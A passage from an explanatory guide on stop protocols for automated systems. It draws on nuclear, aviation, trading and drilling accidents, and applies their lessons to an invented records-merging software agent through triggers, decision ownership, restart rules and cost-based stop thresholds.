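The rule has exceptions. ONR may accept a faster response from a crane driver because he is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, the protective action may be to evacuate, which can take less than half an hour. Owners of older plants can argue case by case for relying on earlier human action if automation is not reasonably practicable. ONR also accepts realistic estimates in place of the fixed 30 minutes when analysts calculate the probability of accidents or study very severe ones.

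Other industries use shorter times. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article, standards for process plants treat an operator's response as valid protection if it takes 10 to 15 minutes, and a plant with only seconds to spare needs an automatic shutdown. The 30-minute figure was never a measurement of human performance, so a company with a different kind of system has little reason to copy it. The crane driver's case is a better guide because it shows what makes a fast response believable.

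### The American standard

The United States instead uses a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, first published in 1984, that calculates the time by adding up its parts. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, the standard set simple timing tests for deciding early in a design whether operators could start a safety system or it had to start automatically. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), also covers how to validate, track and document the times.

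The method divides the response into three intervals. Indication lasts from the start of the event to the first sign of it in the control room. Diagnosis lasts from that sign to the earliest moment when analysts may assume that operators start to act. Manipulation is the time needed to carry out the actions, counted as at least one minute per action.

It is harder to judge how well the evidence supports the intervals. An earlier edition, in an extract published by GlobalSpec, states that its intervals are within "the nominal range of empirically valid response times". But in 1995 an advisory committee told the NRC not to rely on the 1994 edition to settle the agency's search for a time criterion, because the edition's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC had begun the search in 1978 and ended it in 2000 without a new requirement, on the grounds that better training, simulators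 and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

Companies have an incentive to underestimate the diagnosis interval, since it is the hardest to measure. An industry paper on digital control systems argued that if two separate alarms pointed operators to the same procedure, diagnosis would take no longer than a single manipulation. NRC staff (2008) objected that instant diagnosis seemed unrealistic. They wrote that if an accident coincided with a software fault, a cascade of alarms would delay operators.

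### When the clock starts

The same staff found that the industry paper had a more basic gap in how it defined time limits. The paper listed actions that existing plants expected operators to take in "less than 30 minutes" or "less than 15 minutes". A reviewer asked in the margin, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The limit might have started at the event itself or at the first sign of it. Beside another entry, the reviewer asked whether the figure was the minimum time operators must have or the maximum time they could take.

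The British and European texts also differ on when to start counting. WENRA counts its 30 minutes from the initiating event. ONR's underlying principle is to count from the start of the safety system, but in its guide ONR tells analysts to start when the instruments show the operator that the plant needs the system. ONR observes that these moments nearly coincide for many events. They do not coincide in a silent failure like the one on the Royal Majesty, whose crew never noticed that the ship had lost its satellite signal. A 30-minute limit that began when the crew became aware of the loss would never have started.

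For the records agent, the deadline protects the records only if the analyst counts from the failure. Suppose the failure begins at 10:00, just after a check, the next check sends a page at 10:10, and the analyst reads it at 10:15. Under the rule "stop the agent within 50 minutes", she has until 10:50 if she counts from the failure, 11:00 if she counts from the page, and 11:05 if she counts from reading it. By 11:00 the agent has made 400 more edits than the backup can restore, and by 11:05 the excess is 600.

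Counting from the start of the failure is the only safe choice of the three, but at 10:15 the analyst doesn't know when that was. If the company trusts its check, it can count from the last clean one, whose time she can find in the log, because the failure cannot have started before then.

### The 737 MAX: four seconds on paper

Under the 30-minute rule, operators don't have to diagnose the problem in the first minutes of an emergency, whereas the design of the Boeing 737 MAX depended on pilots doing so within seconds. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, the nose-down function described earlier.

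According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing relied on four assumptions, which agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the heavy force on the control column.
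- Trained crews would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

These assumptions contain no figure in seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* cites FAA guidance that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer, the fault that Boeing expected them to see, in four seconds. (The stabilizer is the movable surface on the tail that MCAS adjusted.)

Because Boeing expected pilots to react in time, it classed the unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", which meant less strict requirements for equipment, procedures and training. After the first crash, a Boeing official told a pilots' union that the function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". In other words, the pilot was the backup for a function that could act on a single faulty sensor and that Boeing had not told pilots about.

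Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator. It made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavy. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement. In flight, that fault also shook the captain's control column, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore measured how pilots responded to a few clear signs, whereas real crews had to pick those signs out from several others.

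Three crews met the full set of warnings, and each responded differently. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flying the same aircraft countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the trim was moving by itself, then switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The next day's crew countered the movements more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

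The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and said in a separate statement that it had not analysed the pilots' actions on the accident flights.

In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes an email from that November in which one employee told another, "The reaction time was long." The House committee found the result in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

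One slow response by a test pilot was enough to refute the assumption that a trained pilot could always be relied on to react within four seconds, though it does not show how quickly pilots react in general. There is little reason to expect airline pilots to be faster. The accidents do not confirm ten seconds as the limit, since both crews kept flying for minutes after MCAS first activated. The NTSB found that during those minutes the crews had no tools for working out which response would be most effective. A faster reaction to the first movement might have saved them, but so might a display that pointed to the right action.

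The NTSB asked the FAA to require that manufacturers, when they assume pilots will respond immediately to a fault, consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked for better ways to validate such assumptions, and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The company with the records agent could apply the first recommendation with little effort. Before relying on an analyst to interpret the merges in 15 minutes, it could time one in a drill while customers' complaints and pages from other software also arrive.

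## Setting the trigger and naming who decides

Staff need 35 minutes to stop the records agent by day, and the analyst spends 15 of them interpreting the merges. The trigger partly determines how long that step takes, because explaining a problem takes longer than seeing that one exists. In a nuclear plant, a crew using an event-based procedure first works out which fault has occurred, such as a broken pipe, and then follows the instructions for that fault. Under a symptom-based procedure, the crew acts on what the instruments show, whatever the cause. American plants relied on event-based procedures until the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979.

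### Three Mile Island: symptoms that matched no procedure

Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the NRC's inquiry in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980). They built a full-scale model of the control room from photographs, and the crew walked through their actions in it.

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let some of the water out. The reactor shut down after about eight seconds and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and the core suffered extensive damage.

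A red light on the panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the crew believed that the valve had closed. No instrument measured the flow beyond the valve, so they had to infer it from the temperature of the exhaust pipe. That pipe was at about 280 degrees, compared with 220 for the pipes of the neighbouring safety valves. The crew expected some heat because they knew of an earlier leak, and nobody had told them what temperature was too high. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were outside the main operating area and kept no record of trends.

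After two minutes, the low pressure automatically started the injection of emergency cooling water. Meanwhile the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. The crew had learned in training never to let that tank fill up, and to take a high level as proof that water covered the core. A high level no longer proved this once steam began to form elsewhere in the system. The crew cut back the injection at about four minutes and kept it low until about 100 minutes.

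The operators' procedure for a loss of coolant listed the symptoms as low pressure and a low level, but they saw low pressure and a high level. A trainer from the plant's operating company later testified that the relevant procedure contained no direct criteria for reducing the injection, and that the operators had fallen back on their general training.

Water was collecting in the reactor building, and the crew suspected a leaking steam generator. When they isolated it, the pressure in the building dropped slightly, which seemed to confirm the theory. The shift supervisor and one operator spent most of the first hour on separate problems with the steam generators and the pumps that supplied them. The crew did not take the pipe temperatures as a sign that the relief valve might be leaking until 138 minutes into the accident. They then closed a second valve behind it, and the building pressure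 fell at once.

The crew did have clear limits for one decision, when to shut down the main coolant pumps. As steam mixed with the water, the pumps vibrated and passed those limits. The crew hesitated because the pumps were moving water through the core, but they followed the rule and had stopped all the pumps by 101 minutes. They had no such limits for deciding how much water the core needed, only general training.

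Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from the equipment, displays, procedures and training rather than from deficient operators. Their study set out to look for such causes, so readers may discount this general conclusion a little. But the record clearly shows that the written symptoms did not match the crew's readings.

### Acting without a diagnosis

The IAEA now prefers symptom-based procedures for several reasons, although it accepts either kind for the accidents a plant's designers planned for. Under an event-based procedure, the crew must identify the event correctly before they can choose the best action, and they may face one they have never trained for. Analysts can study only a finite number of events, and usually assume that each will unfold in a set way. Event-based procedures also lack links to one another, so a crew facing two faults at once has no prescribed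 way to combine the instructions.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Task HF4* aimed for procedures that would let operators control a disturbance "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". Engineers achieved this by organising the instructions around safety functions, the things a plant must keep doing to prevent a meltdown or a release of radiation. *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation* (Corcoran, Porter and colleagues, 1981) proposed a hierarchy of these functions for operators to use. The version for Westinghouse reactors has six: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, carrying heat away, keeping the reactor vessel intact, keeping the containment building intact, and keeping enough water in the system.

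The crew checks each function against measured values and, if one is failing, turns to the procedure for restoring it. For example, *EOP-CFST-1*, a page of unofficial exam notes, puts core cooling in the most serious category if the coolant pumps are off, the five hottest thermometers at the core read above 700°F, and the vessel's water-level gauge reads 39 percent or less. The notes specify which range of the gauge to use, because another range does not extend down to the core. The crew can apply this test without knowing where the water went.

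A similar rule might have changed the outcome at Three Mile Island. According to Malone and colleagues' timeline, the cooling water was at its boiling point from about the sixth minute. If the crew had been required to keep the injection at full flow unless the water was well below boiling, they would have had reason to restore full flow more than two hours before they found the open valve.

One weakness of symptom-based procedures, raised in *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, is that different accidents can share the same symptoms. At Marshall, a rupture and a vapour gap did. A symptom-based rule is therefore safe only if its action suits every likely cause of the symptom. Shutting the pipeline down suited both causes, but pumping in more oil was wrong for a rupture. For nuclear plants, the IAEA asks for an analysis showing that the standard actions for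 each safety function can cope with the most severe threat to it. This takes a lot of work in advance, and the crew still has to judge whether each step applies and whether it is helping.

Event-based procedures are still useful when the fault is obvious or there is time to find it. They allow a precise repair, whereas an action that must suit every cause is often blunt, such as a full shutdown. For most organisations, it makes sense to reach a safe state by acting on symptoms alone, then diagnose and repair the fault.

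### The parts of a trigger

A good trigger combines an observable quantity with a threshold, a duration and, if there are several signs, a rule for combining them.

The quantity should reflect what the system has done, not what it was commanded to do. The red light at Three Mile Island failed this test, and so would a message from the records agent that a merge "succeeded", which means only that the database accepted it. To learn whether the two records belonged to the same customer, the company needs independent evidence, such as the dates of birth in the original records.

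The threshold has to allow for measurement error. The IAEA wants plants to assess the uncertainty in every reading that a decision depends on, along with the margin. If high values are dangerous and a gauge can read 5 percent too low, the threshold has to be at least 5 percent below the dangerous level.

Requiring the trigger condition to last for a set time keeps brief disturbances from setting off the protocol. Enbridge's leak software used a short window for large discrepancies and longer windows for small ones, which makes sense because a large leak does its damage sooner. But waiting reduces the time margin. If the company using the records agent required two bad checks in a row before stopping it, the daytime margin would shrink from 15 minutes to five.

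How a trigger combines signs can matter more than the threshold for any one of them. Suppose two independent signs each appear in 90 percent of real failures and 5 percent of normal checks. Requiring both signs catches 81 percent of failures, with false alarms in 0.25 percent of normal checks. Requiring at least one catches 99 percent, with false alarms in almost 10 percent. The crew at Three Mile Island had learned to expect low pressure and a low level together, so one misleading gauge kept them from recognizing the accident. Enbridge's rule was better designed, since one sign started a ten-minute limit and three required an immediate shutdown. In practice, though, signs are rarely independent, and two that rely on the same sensor can be wrong together.

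### Missed failures and false alarms

If the company replaced "intervene if necessary" with the firmer-sounding "stop the agent if it makes significant errors", the instruction would still be a discretion clause, because two people could disagree about which errors were significant.

A measurable version might work as follows. Suppose that half of the agent's edits are merges, so that it makes 200 every ten minutes. The automatic check takes 50 of them and counts how many joined records with different dates of birth. Because of typing errors, this happens in 2 percent of merges even when the agent is working well. Suppose a failure raises the figure to 10 percent. If mismatches occur independently of one another, the binomial distribution gives these results for 144 checks a day:

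| Stop the agent if | Needless stops | Chance that one check catches the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more of 50 merges mismatch | about 11 a day | 89% |
| 4 or more of 50 | 2 or 3 a day | 75% |
| 5 or more of 50 | about one every two days | 57% |
| 6 or more of 50 | about one every two weeks | 38% |
| 13 or more of 200 | about one a month | 97% |

If the company checks 50 merges, it can reduce needless stops only by missing more failures. Checking all 200 reduces both, and software can easily make the extra comparisons. A person reading merges by hand couldn't keep up and would have to accept a worse trade-off between the two.

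Even under the rule of six in 50, six checks in an hour would catch a failure of this size about 95 percent of the time. The failure produces about 16 wrong merges in ten minutes, so the agent would need about 20 hours to exceed what the backup can restore. If every merge were wrong, any rule in the table would stop the agent at the first check covering a full ten minutes of the failure. The company can therefore tolerate some misses when harm grows slowly. How many it should tolerate depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with a needless stop, and the company can turn that comparison into a probability threshold.

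Too many false alarms also make people stop paying attention. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. An operator who starts every shift with at least 52 lit alarms has little reason to react to one more. An analyst who saw 11 needless stops a day would probably soon restart the agent out of habit.

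The company's finished trigger could read:

Stop the agent if any one of these occurs:

- 13 or more of the last 200 merges joined records with different dates of birth.
- The database rejects more than 5 percent of edits in each of three consecutive minutes.
- The automatic check has produced no result for 15 minutes.

The last line covers a failure of the monitoring itself, which would otherwise look as if nothing were wrong. Nothing on the list would catch the swapped days and months from the competitor's files, since the resulting dates are valid. So the company should also let staff stop the agent for reasons that aren't on the list.

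### Who must stop the system, and who may

One person needs the duty to decide whether to stop a system, even if many people have permission to stop it. At Marshall, staff could each leave that duty to someone else. For the records agent, the decision owner is the analyst on call. Any colleague who sees something wrong may also stop the agent, but if a trigger occurs and nobody acts, the company knows that the decision was the analyst's.

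The person who decides needs a named deputy, because the protocol has to work when she is ill, asleep or on another call. If she hasn't acknowledged a page within five minutes, the software can page the deputy, who then takes over the duty. A rule that depends on a department head may fail at 3 a.m. The IAEA recommends designing procedures for the number and qualifications of staff actually available.

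The decision owner also needs the authority to stop the system without approval, because waiting for approval could mean stopping it too late. The analyst should stop the agent first and then tell her manager.

Restarting a system needs a stricter rule than stopping it. People can stop it because they don't understand what it is doing, but they should find out before they restart it. They also have less room for a second mistake. If every edit was wrong and the analyst stops the agent after 35 minutes, it has made 1,400 bad edits and the backup can restore only 600 more. If it restarted with the same fault, it would make another 600 bad edits in 15 minutes, but staff need 35 minutes to stop it.

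Before anyone restarts the agent, the company could require staff to:

- explain the bad merges;
- reverse them, so that the backup has its full capacity again;
- run the corrected agent on a copy of the database;
- get the agreement of a second person, who has seen the evidence.

The agent could then run slowly for its first hour. The same conditions should apply when staff think the alarm was false, though the explanation will be simpler. Otherwise they can choose the label that makes restarting easier, as Enbridge's staff did.

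### The case against wide authority to stop

Managers have good reasons to hesitate before giving many people a stop button. A needless stop can cost money, break promises to customers or leave a task half done. An angry employee or an outsider with a stolen password could use the button for sabotage. Operators may also stop a system to protect themselves from blame and leave others to deal with the consequences.

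A more serious objection is that stopping isn't always safe. The crew at Three Mile Island were free to cut back the emergency injection, and when they did, the core lost water it needed. An aircraft in flight can't pull over and park like a car. In such systems, wide authority to switch things off can do more harm than a slow decision.

That objection limits what the authority should cover, but it doesn't justify requiring permission for every action. People should be free to move the system towards its safe state without asking permission, but should have to meet strict criteria before switching off anything that protects it. ONR's guidance against switching off safety systems that are working correctly follows the same principle. Where no safe state exists, the protocol has to specify a fallback, such as manual control, instead of a stop.

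The risk of sabotage is easier to contain. The company can build the stop control so that it only withdraws the agent's permission to edit and cannot delete or alter data, and it can record who uses the control. An intruder could then do little more than delay the tidying of some addresses. A malicious stop could kill people if it shut down a hospital ventilator or a power grid, so the operators of those systems have reason to require two people to trigger a stop or to keep the control in a guarded room.

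Managers can compare the consequences of a needless stop with those of a late one before they set the trigger. They should avoid punishing anyone for a stop that met the written trigger but turned out to be unnecessary, because staff who expect a reprimand will look for more evidence before they stop.

### Knight Capital: diagnosis in a live market

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the software that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in detail in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so this is the regulator's version of events.

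Knight had written new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. A technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no written procedure required a colleague to check. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when it had filled an order, without retesting the function.

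From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It ultimately lost over $460 million.

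Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account at the opening. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The screen staff were watching didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the position was coming from.

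Knight had no written procedures for responding to such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there as well.

Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but at Knight it relied on the mistaken diagnosis that the new code was to blame. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whichever code was at fault. Knight could have based the trigger for disconnecting it on a plain symptom, that the router was buying and selling more shares than customers had ordered. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance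 on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Disconnecting Knight's router, which handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, would have forced customers' orders to wait or go elsewhere. But losses averaged about $10 million for each minute of unwanted trading, so it is hard to argue that staff needed to be more certain before they disconnected the router.

If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in about one second, too fast for any person to act, so the first stop had to be automatic. Knight knew how to build one, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that fault without reviewing its controls as a whole. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the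 charges. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

A rule for staff would still have been worth having as a backup. If it had required them to disconnect the router after five minutes without an explanation, Knight would have ended up with about a ninth of the positions it actually took on, again assuming that positions grew steadily.

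## Deciding what to do when the signals are ambiguous

Even with a five-minute limit, Knight's staff would have had to decide what counted as an explanation. That decision is hardest when readings fit both a harmless cause and a dangerous one, because people who expect a system to be working can usually find a harmless cause they believe. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon accepted a harmless explanation for such readings, and that evening their well blew out, killing 11 people.

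### Macondo: the "bladder effect"

BP relied on fresh cement at the bottom of its Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, to hold back the oil and gas below. To test the cement, the crew released the pressure in the well, closed the well and watched the gauge. The pressure would stay at zero if the cement was sound and rise if oil or gas was leaking in. The US commission on the spill reconstructed the test in its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011).

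At first the crew could not get the pressure down to zero. They found fluid leaking past a rubber seal and tightened the seal. That fixed the leak, so it could not explain what followed. When they released the pressure again, about 15 barrels of fluid came out, although a calculation would have predicted three to five, and the pressure climbed back to 773 pounds per square inch (psi). They released it a third time, and it rose to 1,400 psi.

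According to BP's witnesses, a supervisor from Transocean, the rig's operator, blamed this on a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above the seal pressed on it and passed the pressure into the well. He told BP's two managers on the rig that "this happens all the time". Every industry expert the commission's lawyers spoke to agreed that no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed it, but the crew had already done that and seen the pressure return.

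They then repeated the test on a second pipe, the kill line. It showed no pressure and no flow for 30 minutes, while the first pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. The two pressures should have matched because both pipes led to the same part of the well. Something may have been blocking the kill line, but the group accepted its reassuring reading and carried on.

The commission's lawyers, judging with hindsight, concluded that the readings "were not ambiguous". Transocean disputes the accounts of BP's witnesses, and the Transocean staff who took the main part in the discussion did not survive. Even so, those present could see at the time that the pressure had come back and that the two gauges disagreed.

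Protocol writers have four devices that make this kind of mistake less likely, and they can combine them.

### Rule out the dangerous cause first

The protocol can require staff to look for evidence against the dangerous cause before they accept a harmless one. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1998) says staff should treat an instrument as accurate unless they can prove otherwise, and use other indications to confirm an unusual reading. For example, a flow gauge can show that a pump is running even though its indicator light is out.

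The second indication has to be one that would be different if the dangerous cause were present. The kill line could not rule out a leak, because a blocked pipe shows zero pressure whether or not the well is leaking.

Suppose the company in our invented example of a records agent adds a check for swapped days and months, which its other triggers miss. The check raises an alarm when the agent changes unusually many dates. The harmless cause would be a batch of old forms in another date format, which the agent is right to convert. Even if the analyst finds such a batch, the agent could still be swapping days and months in it, so she has to compare some of the changed dates with the original forms. She should pick dates on which the day is 12 or lower, since a swap turns any later day into an impossible month.

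This device suits failures that a quick check can confirm or rule out. If no check exists, or the check would take longer than the time available, staff need another instruction.

### Set a timer with a default action

*Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* (Rietz, 2017) describes a timer that American fire codes allow in places such as theatres and operating rooms, if the local authority approves. When a detector reacts, someone must acknowledge the signal at the control panel within 15 seconds, or the alarm sounds. Trained staff then have 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they don't reset it in time, or if a second detector reacts, the alarm sounds.

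The alarm therefore sounds unless staff find a good enough reason to prevent it, and acknowledging the signal gains them only three minutes. The code also allows an arrangement in which someone has to sound the alarm, with no limit on the delay. Rietz writes that the use of this arrangement is extremely limited because the delay could be long. Marshall's ten-minute limit also had a default action, but the people who wanted to keep pumping had to carry it out, whereas the fire panel acts automatically.

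A timer can also leave loopholes, and guidance on declaring emergencies from the US nuclear industry's trade association (NEI, 2012) closes several of them. US plants must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of operators having readings that meet a trigger. Those 15 minutes include checking the readings, so a crew cannot delay the start by querying an instrument. When a trigger requires a condition to last for a set time, the person in charge should declare the emergency as soon as the condition seems likely to last that long. If radioactive material is escaping and nobody knows when the release began, staff must assume that it has already lasted long enough to meet the trigger, unless they have data to the contrary.

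A timer suits a failure when the harm grows slowly enough to leave time for an investigation and the investigation has a fair chance of finding the answer. If a system often gives false alarms, its owner should repair it, and Rietz warns against using a delay to cope with them.

### Escalate as signs accumulate

People often have choices besides stopping and carrying on. NEI divides nuclear emergencies into four levels, based largely on the three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building.

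The lowest level, an "unusual event", covers early signs of something worse. An "alert" means the actual or possible loss of the cladding or the cooling system. Trouble with any two barriers is a "site area emergency", and the plant responds by staffing its emergency centres and sending out monitoring teams. If two barriers are lost and the third is lost or threatened, the plant declares a "general emergency", and the authorities begin measures to protect the public. NEI reserves those measures for the highest level partly because overreacting is also dangerous, for example when people are injured during an evacuation.

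Two separate findings at the alert level still make only an alert. Further alarms about the same barrier don't raise the level, but a problem with another barrier does. Enbridge used a simpler method at Marshall and counted leak triggers, but one fault can set off several of them.

Escalation suits systems where an action between doing nothing and stopping causes little disruption. When the first date alarm arrives, the analyst could slow the records agent to 10 edits a minute while she investigates. She would stop the agent if a second sign appeared.

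### Require an independent check before calling an alarm false

The US Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) defines independent verification as a check by a separate qualified person. The department requires it for critical equipment settings, but a protocol can also require it before anyone labels an alarm "false". At Marshall, one analyst's judgment was enough to label an alarm false.

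The second person also needs to see the evidence before hearing the explanation. Several people at Macondo discussed the 1,400 psi, but they had all heard about the bladder effect from the same colleagues. About an hour after the test, a BP engineer in Houston called the rig with the well's data on his screen. One of the managers told him that they had had problems with the test but had resolved them. The commission's lawyers found no sign that the two men discussed it further. If the manager had asked him to interpret the two pressures, he might have questioned the result.

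The department's 1998 guide contains a simpler version of this approach. If a protective device such as a circuit breaker trips, is reset, and then trips again for no apparent reason, staff should not reset it again until they have found and corrected the cause. The rule lets them treat one unexplained trip as a nuisance but requires them to investigate a second.

An independent check must never delay a stop. It is suitable when a second qualified person can answer before time runs out. Otherwise, staff should stop the system first and have the alarm checked afterwards.

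### How likely must a failure be to justify a stop?

All four devices leave open how much doubt should be enough to stop a system. The answer depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the failure is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the net loss that a stop prevents if the failure is real. On average, stopping saves *pL* and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth doing when:

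pL > (1 − p)C

Adding *pC* to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and so:

p > C/(C + L)

Suppose stopping the records agent costs the company $3,000 in delays and overtime, and letting a failure continue would cost $60,000 in rebuilding records. The company pays the $3,000 even when the stop is justified, so a justified stop saves a net $57,000. The threshold for stopping is therefore a failure probability of 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 57,000), or 5 percent.

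Doctors use a version of this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who put the threshold at 1/(1 + B/H). *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, so this is the same formula with *B* in place of *L* and *H* in place of *C*. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5 percent chance of disease accepts that an untreated disease would be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The company's $57,000 and $3,000 are in the same ratio.

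At exactly 5 percent, 19 stops in every 20 would be needless, and managers may find that absurd. Similarly, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those they apply in practice. A manager who objects should say which figure is wrong. For example, a stop may really cost $10,000 because customers complain, which would raise the threshold to about 17 percent.

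Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which happens when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome to be prevented. The company could easily make this mistake. If an alarm means a 16 percent chance of a fault, and half of all faults would overrun the backup and cost $60,000 each while the rest would cost nothing, carrying on costs an average of 0.16 × 0.5 × $60,000 = $4,800. The $3,000 stop is therefore worthwhile. But if staff take the chance of a fault that would overrun the backup (8 percent) and multiply it by the average loss from all faults ($30,000), they get $2,400 and wrongly carry on.

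The medical rule applies when no further test is available. If the analyst can still learn something at little risk, she should investigate first. The rule then determines the default action for when her time runs out.

### What an alarm is worth

To apply the threshold, the company needs to know how probable a failure is once the alarm has gone off. Suppose the check for unusual date changes runs 100,000 times, and a failure is present in one of every 1,000 runs. If the check detects 90 percent of failures, it raises an alarm for 90 of the 100. If it also gives a false alarm in 2 percent of the 99,900 normal runs, it raises 1,998 false alarms. The probability that any one alarm is real is therefore 90 ÷ 2,088, or about 4.3 percent. The check is fairly accurate, but failures are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about 22 to one.

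| What staff know | Real failures | False alarms | Probability of a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| An alarm and a second independent sign | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| An alarm still unexplained after 15 minutes | 90 | 400 | 18% |
| The same, if staff also explain away half of real failures | 45 | 400 | 10% |
| The same, if staff also explain away 80% of real failures | 18 | 400 | 4.3% |

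After one alarm, the probability of a real failure is just under the 5 percent threshold, so the analyst may keep the agent running while she investigates. The second row adds a customer's complaint about a wrong date. Such a complaint arrives in half of real failures but only 5 percent of false alarms, so it is ten times as likely when the failure is real. That raises the probability to 31 percent, and she should stop the agent. A second program that reads the same list of edits would not count as an independent sign, because the same harmless batch of forms would set it off.

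The third row assumes that staff explain 80 percent of false alarms within 15 minutes and never explain away a real failure, because a correct investigation would expose it. If they have found no explanation by then, the probability of a real failure rises to 18 percent, well above the threshold, so the default action should be to stop.

That result depends on the quality of the explanations. If staff explain away real failures as often as false alarms, as in the last row, their explanations are useless and the probability stays at 4.3 percent. The default to stop remains correct until staff explain away about three-quarters of real failures. But long before that point, the agent keeps running through real failures that staff have labelled harmless, including 45 of the 90 that the check detected in the fourth row. The independent check is meant to catch these cases.

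A company can also require explanations to be documented in advance. Under the federal pipeline rule as Louisiana has adopted it, a pressure loss beyond a set limit can signal a rupture if it is "unanticipated or unexplained". An operator that wants an exception must already have documented the operational need for it in its written procedures, so an explanation devised during the event is not enough.

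The threshold can differ between day and night. At night nobody is waiting for tidy dates, so a needless stop might cost only $500. That puts the threshold below 1 percent, so a single alarm is enough to justify an automatic stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

The records agent is an easy case because stopping it causes little disruption and harms nobody. If stopping would make a real failure worse, *L* is negative and stopping is not justified, however likely the failure is. An example is switching off the ventilator of a patient who cannot breathe unaided.

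Between these extremes, it helps to apply the rule to each possible action separately. Suppose a driverless car in a live motorway lane gets an unexplained sensor warning that has an 18 percent chance of being real. If a needless stop in the lane did a quarter as much harm as stopping would prevent in a real failure, the threshold would be 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent, and the car should not stop there. If needlessly pulling on to the hard shoulder did only a fiftieth as much harm as pulling over would prevent in a real failure, the threshold would be about 2 percent, and the car should pull over.

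The protocol can make this choice in advance by naming a safe state for each phase of operation. The Department of Energy's guide allows for this when it authorises operators in an emergency to reach "a safe operating or shutdown condition". In simplified form, such a list might read:

| Phase | Default action if the warning stays unexplained |
|---|---|
| Airliner early in its take-off run | Brake to a stop on the runway |
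| Airliner too fast to stop on the runway | Take off, then return and land |
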